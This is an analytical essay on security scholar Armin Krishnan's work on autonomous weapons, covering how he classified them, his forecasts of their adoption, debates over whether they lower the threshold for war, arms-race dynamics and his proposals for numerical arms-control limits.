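# Armin Krishnan on the strategic risks of autonomous weapons

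## Krishnan's writings and his view of military robots

Armin Krishnan is a German-born scholar of security studies who teaches at East Carolina University in the United States. In 2009 he published one of the first books on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lawyers and philosophers had already begun to ask whether such machines could obey the laws of war and who would be responsible for their mistakes. Krishnan asked this too, but he also treated the weapons as a problem of international security. He worried that robots would make it politically easier for governments to use force, that the technology would spread and provoke arms races, and that the machines might escape control or accidentally turn a crisis into a war. He did not think a total ban would work, and he was not sure one was desirable, since better weapons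 might spare lives.

### From contractors to robots

Krishnan came to military robots through his research on military contracting. His curriculum vitae (2019) lists a dissertation at Munich on the political theories of Carl Schmitt and Niklas Luhmann, then a doctorate at the University of Salford in 2006 on military privatisation, and in 2008 a book on military contracting, *War as Business*. He explained his move to robotics in an interview that Gerhard Dabringer published in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), a volume from an institute of the Austrian defence ministry. Peter Singer, an American writer on military affairs, had already covered private military firms, so Krishnan looked for a related problem and found it in the defence industry's shift from selling hardware to selling services. Armed forces were hiring contractors mostly to maintain and run complicated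 equipment, seldom to fight, and more and more of that equipment was automated.

Krishnan published his main texts on robots between 2009 and 2013. The article "Automating War: The Need for Regulation" appeared in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2009, the same year as the book *Killer Robots*. The interview with Dabringer followed in 2010 and two short essays in 2013. He then wrote mostly about other subjects, including military neuroscience and covert action. East Carolina University's profile of him lists his latest book as a 2025 study of Havana Syndrome, the unexplained illness that American diplomats and intelligence officers have reported.

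### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the opening chapter of *Killer Robots*, Krishnan defines a robot as a programmed machine that can sense and act on its environment, which excludes plain remote-controlled devices. He divides military robots into teleoperated and autonomous ones. A remote human operator does the perceiving and thinking for a teleoperated weapon and decides its attacks. His example is the Predator drone that CIA operators used in November 2002 to fire a missile at a car in Yemen, killing everyone inside. He pointed Dabringer to the SGR-1 as an example of an autonomous weapon. This stationary sentry robot from the South Korean firm Samsung Techwin controls lethal weapons and can operate without a human at the trigger.

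Krishnan recognized that the line between teleoperated and autonomous robots is not always clear. Even a teleoperated drone may fly itself home when it loses contact with its operator. He also expected each operator to oversee more and more machines, leaving the machines to make most decisions and the human to step in only when something went wrong. An army could then truthfully say that a human was "in the loop" even if that human did little more than supervise.

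By 2013 he had a more detailed classification. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, his essay for the website E-International Relations (E-IR), described autonomy as a spectrum and identified three points on it. Weapons at the low end attack a predetermined target, as a cruise missile does when it follows a programmed course to a target chosen by a human. Rule-based weapons are in the middle. Their programmers fix in advance what they may attack, where and in what circumstances. A sentry gun that fires only on certain kinds of intruder inside a closed border strip would fit this category. Krishnan thought that engineers could make such machines comply with the laws of war, but he also called them "dumb robots" because an enemy who works out the rules can defeat them. Self-learning machines are at the high end. They keep improving by trial and error and may come to behave in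 ways that their engineers never foresaw. He cited no weapon of this kind, only software techniques such as genetic algorithms.

This usage is broader than the definition given above, which excludes an ordinary cruise missile because a human picks its target. Krishnan's lowest class includes an imagined micro-drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill one particular person. A human has supplied the name, but the machine determines which face matches it, and that is already a good part of selecting a target. The scheme also fits machine learning awkwardly. Engineers can train a target-recognition system on data and then freeze it before deployment. Such a system does not learn in the field, but it does not apply rules that anyone wrote down either.

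Krishnan cared more about a weapon's purpose. Highly automated defensive weapons, such as air and missile defences and smart mines, have existed since the early 1980s, and he noted in the E-IR essay that few people thought them more immoral than other weapons with the same purpose. They lack the mobility and endurance to seek out victims, recognise only a narrow set of targets, and need a human to switch them on and reload them. They also tend to operate where there are few civilians, along borders, at sea or in outer space. An offensive autonomous weapon would move through places where people live, and could commit a war crime by misidentifying a target. In 2013 he judged offensive roles to be beyond the existing technology.

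Krishnan told Dabringer that the ideal job for an autonomous weapon would be to stop an armoured column crossing uninhabited terrain, which was how NATO planners had pictured a Soviet attack in the 1980s. In Iraq and Afghanistan, Western forces faced people who drove civilian trucks or rode horses, and a machine built to recognise tanks would have been of little use there. So the distinction depends on where the weapon is used and what it targets, and has little to do with who started the war. Those uses can change while the hardware stays the same. Krishnan expected the change to be gradual. If sentry robots built up a good record on closed borders, armies and police forces would be tempted to send them into cities.

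### The forecast of 2009

In "Automating War", Krishnan argued that robotic weapons such as unmanned vehicles could largely replace human soldiers in the battlespace within one or two decades. He claimed that these weapons would become increasingly autonomous for technical, economic and operational reasons. He also warned that they could bring new dangers to international security, which governments should deal with before the weapons entered service and spread widely.

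The third claim does not depend on the first. A state that keeps all its soldiers and adds a few hundred autonomous missiles may still frighten a neighbour into arming, or lose control of a missile at a bad moment. This matters because the first claim is the weakest. Read literally, it should come true between 2019 and 2029. Krishnan was more careful in *Killer Robots*, where he expected the most advanced armed forces to introduce lethal robots "in larger numbers" within five to ten years, but left their roles and degree of autonomy open and warned against exaggerated hopes for the near term.

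Krishnan had some reason to expect fast change. The Pentagon's stock of unmanned aircraft had grown from 50 to more than 5,000 in under a decade. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in which none of the 15 entrants got further than eight miles; a year later five vehicles finished. But he overstated one piece of evidence, writing that Congress had mandated that a third of all combat aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of all ground vehicles by 2015. The statute, which Liu quotes in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (2013), set these shares only as "a goal", and only for deep-strike aircraft and ground combat vehicles.

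Within a few years Krishnan had moderated his view. In the second of his 2013 essays, which Robohub republished as *Robots, soldiers and cyborgs* (2014), he called progress towards autonomous military robots "surprisingly slow" and wrote that unmanned weapons might never entirely replace human soldiers. The humanoid prototypes of the time lacked a portable power source and were intelligent enough only for very limited non-combat work.

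### Why he expected armies to adopt them

Krishnan's reasons for expecting armies to adopt robots have held up better than his predicted dates. He first argued in the book that as societies come to value individual life and freedom more highly, they tolerate fewer dead soldiers, so armies look for ways to fight with fewer people. He feared that this would also make wars easier to start. He also thought robots could perform better than soldiers, since they feel no pain or fear and might shoot more precisely. He believed the Predator had already proved that a robotic system could outperform a crewed one in some roles.

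Krishnan also thought that replacing soldiers on a large scale with robots, which need no salary, could cut defence budgets substantially. The evidence from drones was mixed. In their introduction to the interview volume, John Canning and Dabringer observed that unmanned aircraft were generally cheaper to build and deploy than crewed ones, but that the round-the-clock surveillance they made possible required more staff. Personnel is typically the largest cost over a weapon's life, which explains the push they described from one operator per machine to one operator for many. Teleoperated machines still need paid operators, so the real saving comes only when the machines need less supervision. Cost is therefore a stronger argument for Krishnan's second claim, that robots would become more autonomous, than for using robots in general.

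Krishnan's last reason was "the lure of new technology", which he told Dabringer is so great that armed forces can ignore doubts about usefulness. He had started out a sceptic, because DARPA's attempts at a robot army in the 1980s had achieved very little and he could not see what robots would contribute against guerrillas and terrorists. He then decided that this might not matter, since a new weapon will eventually acquire a purpose. He also argued that automation had already proved itself in civilian industry and that nobody could keep the military artificially behind. He expected resistance from tradition-minded officers, but thought the public would get used to robotic warfare much as it had got used to mobile phones and the Internet.

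This explanation is hard to test because useful and useless weapons would both confirm it. Krishnan's own later reporting counts somewhat against it, since it describes a case in which usefulness did decide the matter. In the Robohub essay, he noted that the Pentagon planned to cut its fleets of Predators and similar drones, partly because budgets were tight and partly because the aircraft could not survive against modern air defences.

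### Hopes, fears and the first readers

Krishnan never settled whether military robots would be good or bad. He thought existing law posed no serious barrier to robotic weapons, though he also found the legal and moral framework for war "utterly unprepared" for them. He saw no sense in demanding perfect accuracy from a machine when bad human decisions and legal conventional weapons had killed large numbers of civilians in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He told Dabringer that, in the best case, military robotics could limit violence and fewer people would suffer from war. In the worst case, humans would take part in war only as "targets and victims".

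In 2010, Krishnan was most troubled by how autonomous weapons would affect the people doing the killing. Soldiers who deploy a machine that picks its own targets become managers of violence. They may stop feeling guilty about deaths that no person chose, and more people may die as a result, even if all of them are lawful targets. He also feared that robots would make assassination so easy that states would build a way of war around it. He tentatively hoped that states might treat autonomous weapons like nuclear weapons, keeping them as a deterrent while a taboo developed against using them, at least in smaller wars. He called this "just speculation", which seems right, because a taboo protects best when any breach is shocking and unmistakable, and an autonomous strike may look just like a teleoperated one.

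One early reviewer of *Killer Robots* (2009) saw Krishnan's uncertainty as the core of the book, since he marvels at what robots will be able to do and, a few pages later, warns that they might destroy life on Earth. Others welcomed it as an introduction to a new field. The publisher's page quotes the review journal *Choice*, which highly recommended the book and suggested it for engineering ethics courses, and the *Australian Defence Force Journal*, whose reviewer saw it as a textbook and a starting point for other people's research. Publishers choose favorable quotes, but these praise the book more as a survey than for its thesis.

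International lawyers took notice of the book early. Marten Zwanenburg (2010) reviewed it for *Human Rights & Human Welfare*. Vik Kanwar, in *Post-human humanitarian law* (2011), considered it alongside three other books from 2009, by Singer, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the lawyer William Boothby. Kanwar concluded that the gradual removal of humans from the battlefield was a greater worry for the law of war than the arrival of robots. This is close to Krishnan's point about operators being reduced to supervisors. Liu used the book for its definitions and its count of countries with robotics programmes, and cited nothing beyond page 59 of about 200. The strategic warnings come at the end, in a chapter called "Dangerous Futures and Arms Control".

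### The turn of 2013

In the E-IR essay, Krishnan became more concerned with how governments would use military robots than with the robots themselves. He now thought it a mistake to worry chiefly about making robots behave ethically, since engineers could surely build weapons that met the accepted standards. A well-meaning government might install ethical safeguards and then remove them when it faced defeat. A criminal government might use the weapons against its own population, and the robots would not hesitate as soldiers normally do. He thought future genocides could be faster and larger than any before. He also imagined police drones circling overhead with authority to disable or kill anyone on a watch list.

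The idea was not entirely new, since in 2010 Krishnan had already wanted to keep the technology away from authoritarian regimes, but the importance he gave it had changed. Part of his argument is weak. He held that only a small number of psychopaths and sociopaths make effective killers, yet enough ordinary men were willing to carry out the genocides of the twentieth century. That objection does not affect his point about speed and scale, or the simpler point, which he left implicit, that a ruler who needs fewer soldiers has fewer people to persuade.

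Later the same year, in the essay that Robohub reprinted, Krishnan still warned that fully autonomous robots could easily turn out to be uncontrollable, but he thought it more likely that problems would come from the drugs, implants and exoskeletons with which armies might alter their own soldiers. His more recent remarks return to his 2013 fear about state power, in a darker and much less specific form. According to the host's summary of an interview with the podcast *Geopolitics & Empire*, he warns of a coming totalitarian era in which a technocratic "shadow government" enforces its control with biometrics, AI targeting and autonomous robots.

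## Whether robots make it politically easier to use force

Governments that go to war tend to lose support at home as their soldiers die. Sending robots instead would lower the threshold for war. A government that loses fewer soldiers faces less opposition, so it may fight over matters for which it would never have risked troops.

In *Killer Robots*, Krishnan begins with modern societies' falling tolerance for soldiers' deaths. He later writes that "states with roboticized forces might behave more aggressively" and that robotic weapons "alter the political calculation for war". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quoted these words to support its claim that leaders would be less reluctant to fight once their troops were out of danger.

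In *Predators or Plowshares*, the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2009) suspected that American interest in unmanned weapons came partly from a belief that the public would not tolerate casualties, which made it harder to use force abroad. He thought robots would promote "the illusion that war can be fought without casualties", and that governments might become much more willing to go to war. They would also find it easier to keep their military adventures out of public view. A year later Sparrow told Dabringer that the enthusiasm for military robots was a perverse result of the anti-war movement's success. Because military deaths had become so politically damaging, he said, governments were looking for a way to fight long wars without them.

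### Which wars, and which robots

The argument does not apply equally to all wars or all leaders. FPRI's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019), a commentary from an American foreign-policy think tank, observes that the US public reacts badly to casualties unless it sees the war as a matter of national survival. A country under invasion will fight with or without robots, so robots are more likely to change a government's decision about a distant intervention it could avoid. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager write that leaders who answer directly to their publics have found it hardest to pursue conflicts and therefore gain most from a more "palatable" way of fighting.

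Most of the saving in soldiers' lives comes from remote control, which already keeps a Predator's crew out of danger, so it is less clear that autonomy adds much. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller 2016) argues that autonomous weapons would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with the remote-controlled weapons that states already have. This is a good reply for small campaigns against poorly armed enemies, but teleoperation has limits. Sparrow noted that the satellite links are an obvious target for an enemy, and Krishnan told Dabringer that technology still restricted how many teleoperated weapons an army could run at once. Autonomous weapons could avoid both limits, which would extend low-casualty warfare to bigger wars and to opponents who can jam a signal.

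Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, uses the Obama administration's drone policies to argue that if drones do make war easier, the reason may have little to do with concern for soldiers' lives and much more to do with domestic politics and international relations. The political scientist Gartzke (2019) notes in *Blood and robots* that governments have fought with drones across borders without officially acknowledging a war, and that technologically advanced states can increasingly start or widen a conflict with little internal debate. If these political advantages are the main attraction, drones could lower the threshold for war even in a country whose public did not much mind casualties.

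### A bargaining example

Reducing what countries lose by fighting does not automatically make war more frequent. Gartzke uses bargaining theory, which holds that because both sides lose something by fighting, there is usually a settlement they would both prefer to war. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to reach it. One common reason is that they disagree about how a war would turn out, and they cannot resolve this by asking each other because each has an incentive to bluff.

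In an invented example, countries A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 20. War is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 40, and B will give up as much as 80, so any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is better than war for both.

If robots cut A's cost to 5, war is worth 55 to A, and the range of acceptable settlements shrinks to between 55 and 80. Peace is still possible, but B has to offer more. An offer of 45, which A would once have accepted, now leads to war, and B could easily make such an offer if it does not realise that A's cost has fallen.

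B might take this risk knowingly. Suppose it can make only one offer and is unsure whether A's cost is 20 or 5. An offer of 55 satisfies A in either case and leaves B with 45. An offer of 40 leaves B with 60 if A's cost is high, but leads to war, worth only 20 to B, if the cost is low. B does better on average by offering 40 if it thinks the chance that A's cost is low is under 37.5%. So the risk of war is greatest while opponents still doubt that robots have made much difference, and it should fall again once they learn otherwise.

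In the model, a lower cost of fighting also lowers the stakes over which A is willing to fight. With a 60% chance of winning, A would fight only for something worth more than about 33 at a cost of 20, but for anything worth more than about 8 at a cost of 5. B may well give in over such small stakes, in which case the result is more bullying and no war. This fits Gartzke's expectation that automation will mainly shift where conflicts occur, bringing peace to some places and force to others that powerful states used to consider marginal. He is not entirely consistent, since his abstract says that conflict will become more frequent, but the model allows for both outcomes.

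If B also acquires robots and its cost falls to 5, only settlements between 55 and 65 remain. The width of this range equals the sum of the two sides' costs, so lower costs leave less room for misjudgment. This calculation leaves out what happens after the first shots, when a government may find it easier to overlook the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot.

### What the surveys found

Gartzke offers theory and historical examples but no new data. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), the political scientists Walsh and Schulzke tested part of the argument with survey experiments. They randomly assigned some people to read about an attack by drones and others to read about one by ground troops. Support for using force was higher when drones did the fighting. In their 2018 book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, they wrote that critics had until then based their case against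 drones largely on anecdotes.

The comparison is flawed because leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in most danger, so people who read about a drone strike may picture a different sort of conflict from people who read about soldiers. Researchers later repeated the design in three experiments, but told subjects that the weather had determined which kind of attack was possible. Support for military action then did not differ between drones and ground troops. This is fairly strong evidence against a large, general effect of the weapon itself, although the weapon could still matter in operations that people already know to be very dangerous.

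A set of four surveys with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany also casts doubt on casualties as the explanation. Respondents in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, as Americans do. But information about reducing the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly change that preference, while ethical and moral arguments reduced support for drone strikes. Perhaps people had already taken the soldiers' safety into account, or perhaps they like drones for other reasons, such as believing that drones are more accurate.

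Even a clear preference for drones would not establish that the threshold for using force had fallen, because someone who would rather send a drone than a platoon may still not want to send either. Drones lower the threshold only where the government would otherwise have done nothing. The surveys also ask for a reaction to a single hypothetical attack, whereas Sparrow was mostly concerned with the loss of public support over a long war as deaths mount. A ten-minute experiment cannot really capture that. Leaders' beliefs about the public also matter. If leaders believe that voters will punish them for casualties, robots will make them bolder even if that belief is wrong.

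### Longer wars and other victims

Gartzke thinks a war that begins without casualties will eventually have them. A state shows that it cares a great deal about the outcome by sending its soldiers to die, so one that sends only machines shows little commitment and may have joined the war merely because it had little to lose. The weaker side therefore has reason to hold out in the hope that its opponent will lose interest, and wars drag on. Gartzke cites the Somali warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid, who persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by inflicting 18 American casualties.

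When a country has no soldiers on the battlefield, its enemy has to find other targets. Gartzke expects attacks on leaders, logistics, allies and eventually civilians, including through terrorism. He expects this even when both sides have robots, because the side whose robots lose can still refuse to surrender, and its opponent must then threaten something more valuable than machines. Human Rights Watch warned about a different group of civilians, those living in the combat zone, because removing soldiers would shift the burden of war onto them and leaders might discount their deaths when deciding whether to fight.

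If governments foresaw attacks on their own cities, war would again become politically riskier, and robots would lower the threshold for using force by less than Sparrow feared. But the drop in military casualties is immediate and nearly certain, while retaliation is uncertain and may come years later under another government. Retaliation also may not work as intended, because attacks on civilians can make a public angrier and more willing to fight, as the attacks of September 2001 did in the United States.

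### Would more force mean more deaths?

Müller thinks that autonomous weapons would probably reduce the overall human suffering in war. This could be true even if he is wrong about how often states would fight. If robots made wars 50% more frequent but halved the number of deaths in each, total deaths would fall by a quarter. They would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. Krishnan conceded in the book that a limited use of autonomous weapons could make warfare less lethal and, in some circumstances, bring worldwide peace.

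The ethicist Wendell Wallach, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, replied in 2015 that a single expansionist leader who starts a war because he expects to lose no troops would disprove any claim that robots save lives in the long run. This goes too far, since the net effect depends on how many people the war kills and how many the robots save elsewhere. But Wallach is right that averages can mislead. A few very large wars account for a large share of war deaths, so even a small increase in the chance of another one could outweigh the lives saved by fighting many small wars more carefully.

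Some of the additional wars might also be worth fighting. Fear of casualties can keep a government from stopping a massacre as well as from launching a foolish invasion. One reader of *On AI Weapons*, Bogosian's case for such weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if machines took over "the lifting, marching and shooting", Western armies could retrain their soldiers for conflict resolution and supervision and become better instruments of human rights. The reader admitted that many past interventions had been so incompetent and callous that people understandably suspect neo-colonial motives. That admission seriously weakens the argument, because robots would make intervention easier without making governments any better at choosing where to intervene, and would reduce the risk to their own soldiers, which is one of the few things that forces them to think hard about that choice.

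### Killing without risk

Krishnan told Dabringer that he wrote his book because of an ethical question: what justifies killing people if one can do it without sacrifice and without putting any lives at risk? He said he still had no final answer on whether this would be a more humane way of waging war or "its ultimate perversion".

Soldiers' permission to kill each other seems to rest partly on the danger that each poses to the other. An enemy who can hurt only a machine poses no such danger, but he may still threaten civilians or allied troops, and killing him could then be justified as defence of others. So killing without risk is not wrong in itself, but it lacks the easiest justification. Krishnan accepted that the laws of war do not require a fair fight and that commanders responsible for their soldiers' lives do not want one. He still thought that any deadly attack by autonomous weapons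 could look like a massacre, even if every victim was a lawful target.

Krishnan also believed that killing without risk is psychologically very difficult, and said that Predator operators seemed to suffer more stress than jet pilots on combat missions. In the same volume, Canning and Dabringer mention air force reports suggesting that the strain might be much smaller than people assumed. If Krishnan was right, the operators' distress gives armies a reason to hand the decision to kill to a machine, which would remove one more obstacle. Sparrow put less weight on distance as such. He pointed out that the crew of a battleship or a B-52 bomber also has little contact with the people it kills, and that societies have tolerated both.

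The threshold for using force could fall furthest in targeted killing, since only one person may be at stake. Human Rights Watch reported that drones had let the United States operate in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Libya without fear of casualties among its own personnel, and that Singer and other military experts believed drones had already lowered the threshold for war. This is hard to confirm because nobody knows how many of the strikes special forces would have carried out if drones had not been available.

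Krishnan compared drone strikes to earlier ambushes in which British SAS soldiers killed IRA members. He thought such killings were legitimate if the person posed an immediate threat and could not be arrested, but he seriously doubted that governments had always met these conditions. He worried that robots make it "so easy" to kill particular individuals, who may or may not be guilty of anything, and that governments often call people terrorists for political convenience. As a precedent he cited the Phoenix Program, a CIA effort in the Vietnam War to destroy the Vietcong's political organisation through arrests and killings, in which he said 20,000 South Vietnamese died. He thought covert microrobots could take this much further, and he wanted the West to stop using targeted killing against terrorism altogether.

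Phoenix is an awkward example for Krishnan because it shows that a state can run a huge assassination campaign without robots. The state mainly needs informers and a willingness to act on doubtful information. Robots would supply neither, but they would let a state continue such a campaign in countries where sending a team of killers would be too dangerous or embarrassing.

### Force at home

In his 2013 E-IR essay, Krishnan warned that a criminal government could turn robots on its own population. This extended an idea from his book, where he called people's natural inhibition against killing one of the greatest restraints on cruelty in war, so strong that "most people would rather die than kill somebody".

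Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument a year earlier that relies on a weaker claim about human nature. Even hardened troops may eventually turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. The argument holds as long as some soldiers might refuse at a critical moment, perhaps because they have relatives in the crowd or think the regime is about to fall.

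The political argument also applies to autocrats, but for a different reason. An autocrat may not care much about casualties, because voters cannot remove him, but he depends on the obedience of his army and police. With robots, he would have fewer people to keep loyal, and he could choose and pay them carefully. He would still need technicians to refuel, reload and repair the machines, as Krishnan noted of the automated defences of his time, and technicians can go on strike or commit sabotage.

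Autonomy makes much more difference to the use of force at home than to casualties abroad. Teleoperated drones already keep their operators safe, so autonomy adds little protection, but it removes the operator's ability to refuse to fire on a crowd.

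## Arms races, proliferation and Krishnan's proposals for limits

Krishnan wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from authoritarian regimes, terrorists and private military companies, but he expected this to be very difficult. In 2010 he told Dabringer that more than 40 states were developing autonomous weapons. That number probably covers military robotics in general, because he also said that most modern armed forces were only starting to introduce teleoperated drones. The United States had almost 200 Predators, Britain had two of the more heavily armed Reapers, and Germany was still considering a purchase.

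### Why he expected the weapons to spread

Krishnan used the spread of cruise missiles as a precedent. The technology spread quickly in the 1990s, and by 2010 more than 25 countries could build a cruise missile. He named Russia, Ukraine, China and Iran as suppliers and thought the West could do little to stop them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary association of 34 countries that tries to stop the spread of unmanned delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, did not cover cruise missiles well enough. The comparison is close because a cruise missile that could recognise and choose its own targets would be an autonomous weapon.

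Robots also share many parts with civilian products. Dabringer suggested that this would make components widely available, and Krishnan agreed that people could convert commercial devices into weapons. Heather Roff, who helped draft a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on AI weapons, pointed out in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* that a credit-card-sized computer cost $30. Anyone could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun, though the result would be crude and indiscriminate.

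Krishnan's last reason was that a software update could make many existing weapons far more autonomous. A Predator could in theory go from teleoperated to autonomous without looking any different. So a country that buys teleoperated drones already has most of an autonomous weapon and can add the rest without importing anything.

Krishnan may have made this sound too easy, because software that can reliably tell a tank from a tractor in bad weather is hard to write. He did not trust the computers of 2010 to fight within the laws of war. But a government or armed group that doesn't mind hitting civilian vehicles can use much worse software, so the least careful users may adopt autonomous weapons sooner than armies that insist on testing them.

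### How hidden software feeds an arms race

Krishnan raised hidden software in the interview as a problem for treaty inspectors, and did not use the phrase "arms race". Hidden software is also a problem for a neighbouring country's defence planners. Suppose country A has 1,000 armed drones but only enough operators to fly 100 at a time. Country B can count the drones, but it can't tell whether A has software that would let all 1,000 choose targets on their own. A cautious B will prepare for 1,000 attackers, because it may lose the war if it prepares for 100 and the software exists, whereas it will only have wasted money if it prepares for 1,000 and the software doesn't. If B prepares by buying 1,000 drones of its own, A will have the same worry about B, even if neither country has written the software.

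A could not easily reassure B. Showing B the drones' code would help B defeat them, and A could install different code the next day. The arms spiral is weaker if B spends its money on jammers and anti-aircraft guns, which don't threaten A's territory.

American officials have reasoned similarly. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who promised not to delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events move faster than human reactions. Work added that the United States would have to reconsider if a competitor proved "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", which he thought possible. Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, made a similar case at a 2025 panel, arguing that democracies must keep their technological lead over authoritarian rivals (Digital Watch, *Regulation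 of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

Such fears can be mistaken. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The Soviet Union also stole secrets from the project and got its own bomb sooner. But the Americans lacked that intelligence, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe, so assuming the worst may have been reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong, which is why good intentions alone don't prevent arms races.

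### Roff, Scharre and the term "arms race"

Roff argued that an arms race makes disputes between rivals more likely to involve military force and more likely to escalate once they do. She thought the race would start from the American wish to stay ahead. If the United States learned to fight with swarms of cheap autonomous machines, its competitors would want them too, and each would keep developing the technology for fear of falling behind. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need materials that are hard to get, older and cruder versions would reach many more states and armed groups.

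The link between arms races and war is plausible, but Roff's article offers no data for it. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, since countries that expect to fight each other buy weapons. A build-up can therefore precede a war without causing it, although it may still make the war bloodier.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race the rate exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cites an estimate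 that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. He told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the share was roughly 1%.

Scharre is clearly right by Wallace's definition. Even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in 2020, its whole budget would have grown by only another 0.7%. But spending is a poor measure of competition in cheap weapons. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine had sunk or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with small drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. Two countries could race to build such boats, and frighten each other badly, without much effect on either budget. Scharre's figures also cover AI as a whole, so they can't show how fast spending on autonomous weapons is growing.

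Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations in which the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe. The term fits A and B well. Scharre still worries that countries will automate more just to react as fast as their rivals, and that believing they are in a race will tempt them to skimp on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline, so competition with a rival would add to the pressure armies already face.

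Scharre and Roff therefore disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Krishnan's argument also holds whichever term is used, because it depends on rivals reacting to each other and doesn't require their budgets to rise sharply.

### What Krishnan proposed

Krishnan did not think a complete ban could work, because the countries able to build autonomous weapons would find them too promising to give up. He compared them to nuclear weapons. Many scientists and philosophers campaigned for nuclear abolition in the 1940s and 1950s, but the nuclear powers refused. The world came close to nuclear war several times but survived, and Krishnan saw reasonable hope of cutting the arsenals until even a nuclear war would not threaten humanity's survival. So he looked for ways to limit autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

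Krishnan's first priority was to restrict autonomous weapons to defensive roles, such as guarding closed areas, where they were unlikely to harm civilians. In 2009 he had suggested banning some types of offensive weapon and making special rules for defensive ones. But the same machine can often both attack and defend, so restricting it to defense limits how an army uses it and would be hard to enforce before a war.

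To limit proliferation, Krishnan wanted a control regime for military robotics, modelled on the Missile Technology Control Regime but covering the relevant weapons properly, and hoped that enough countries would join. Wider coverage might not have solved the problem he described, because two of the four suppliers of cruise missile technology that he named, Russia and Ukraine, already belonged to the missile regime, and the other two, China and Iran, did not.

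He proposed that governments require manufacturers of civilian robots to limit the robots' autonomy and uses, so that buyers could not easily turn them into weapons. He thought this would be technically fairly easy and that national laws would be enough. This is probably the weakest of his proposals. A law in one country doesn't bind manufacturers in another, and a builder who starts with Roff's $30 computer can write or download the software. Limits built into finished products could still stop careless or unskilled users.

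Krishnan's proposal for the armies of the major powers began with the problem of verification. He cited the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which included no on-site inspections and which the Soviet Union violated on a massive scale. A treaty that allowed teleoperated weapons and banned autonomous ones would be even harder to police. Inspectors would probably have to read a weapon's source code to learn how autonomous it was, and no country was likely to show them secret military technology.

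Even access to the code might not be enough. Sauer writes that full autonomy will eventually be a matter of "flipping a software switch", and asks how anyone could tell whether a particular weapon was operating autonomously at a particular time. An inspector would also have to confirm that the weapon in the field ran the code its owner had shown.

Krishnan therefore suggested numerical limits on all military robots above a certain size, whether teleoperated or autonomous. Inspectors would only need to count the robots, so neither side would have to trust the other's code. In the example above, a limit of 300 drones would cut the largest attack B has to fear from 1,000 drones to 300, whatever software A was hiding. B would still not know whether it faced 100 attackers or 300, but it would have much less reason to buy 1,000 drones of its own.

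Counting hardware works best for large, expensive machines. Sauer expects future weapons to be cheap, disposable and perhaps 3D-printed, with their intelligence spread across a swarm, so that numbers matter less than capabilities. He would prefer arms control to regulate practices. A size threshold makes the difficulty worse because it leaves out the small drones that are easiest to build and hide. Sauer's alternative brings back the problem Krishnan was trying to avoid, because inspectors can't see a practice such as letting software choose targets.

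Defining a military robot was another obstacle to a treaty. If the definition included cruise missiles, governments would have to limit weapons they already owned and would probably refuse. With a narrow definition, they could design robots that fell just outside it. Krishnan suggested separate treaties instead, for example one on armed aircraft of a certain size and another on armed land vehicles. He admitted that these would take longer to negotiate, since each army would want to protect different machines.

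Krishnan tentatively hoped for a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, assuming that states would keep autonomous weapons as a deterrent. But while a state can prove that it has a nuclear bomb by testing one, secret targeting software deters nobody until its owner reveals it. In 2016, Sauer saw a different taboo emerging, against letting machines decide by themselves to kill. He hoped it would lead to a treaty, as stigma had for other weapons. Governments would have to give up less under Krishnan's taboo, since they could keep the weapons for a major war, but that is when they would be most tempted to use them.

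### What has happened since 2010

Krishnan called robotic terrorism "a hypothetical threat rather than a real threat", although the idea was already old. He mentioned an apparent plan by the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, to kill the politician Franz Josef Strauss in 1977 with a model aircraft full of explosives. He thought terrorists would not bother with new methods while their old ones worked.

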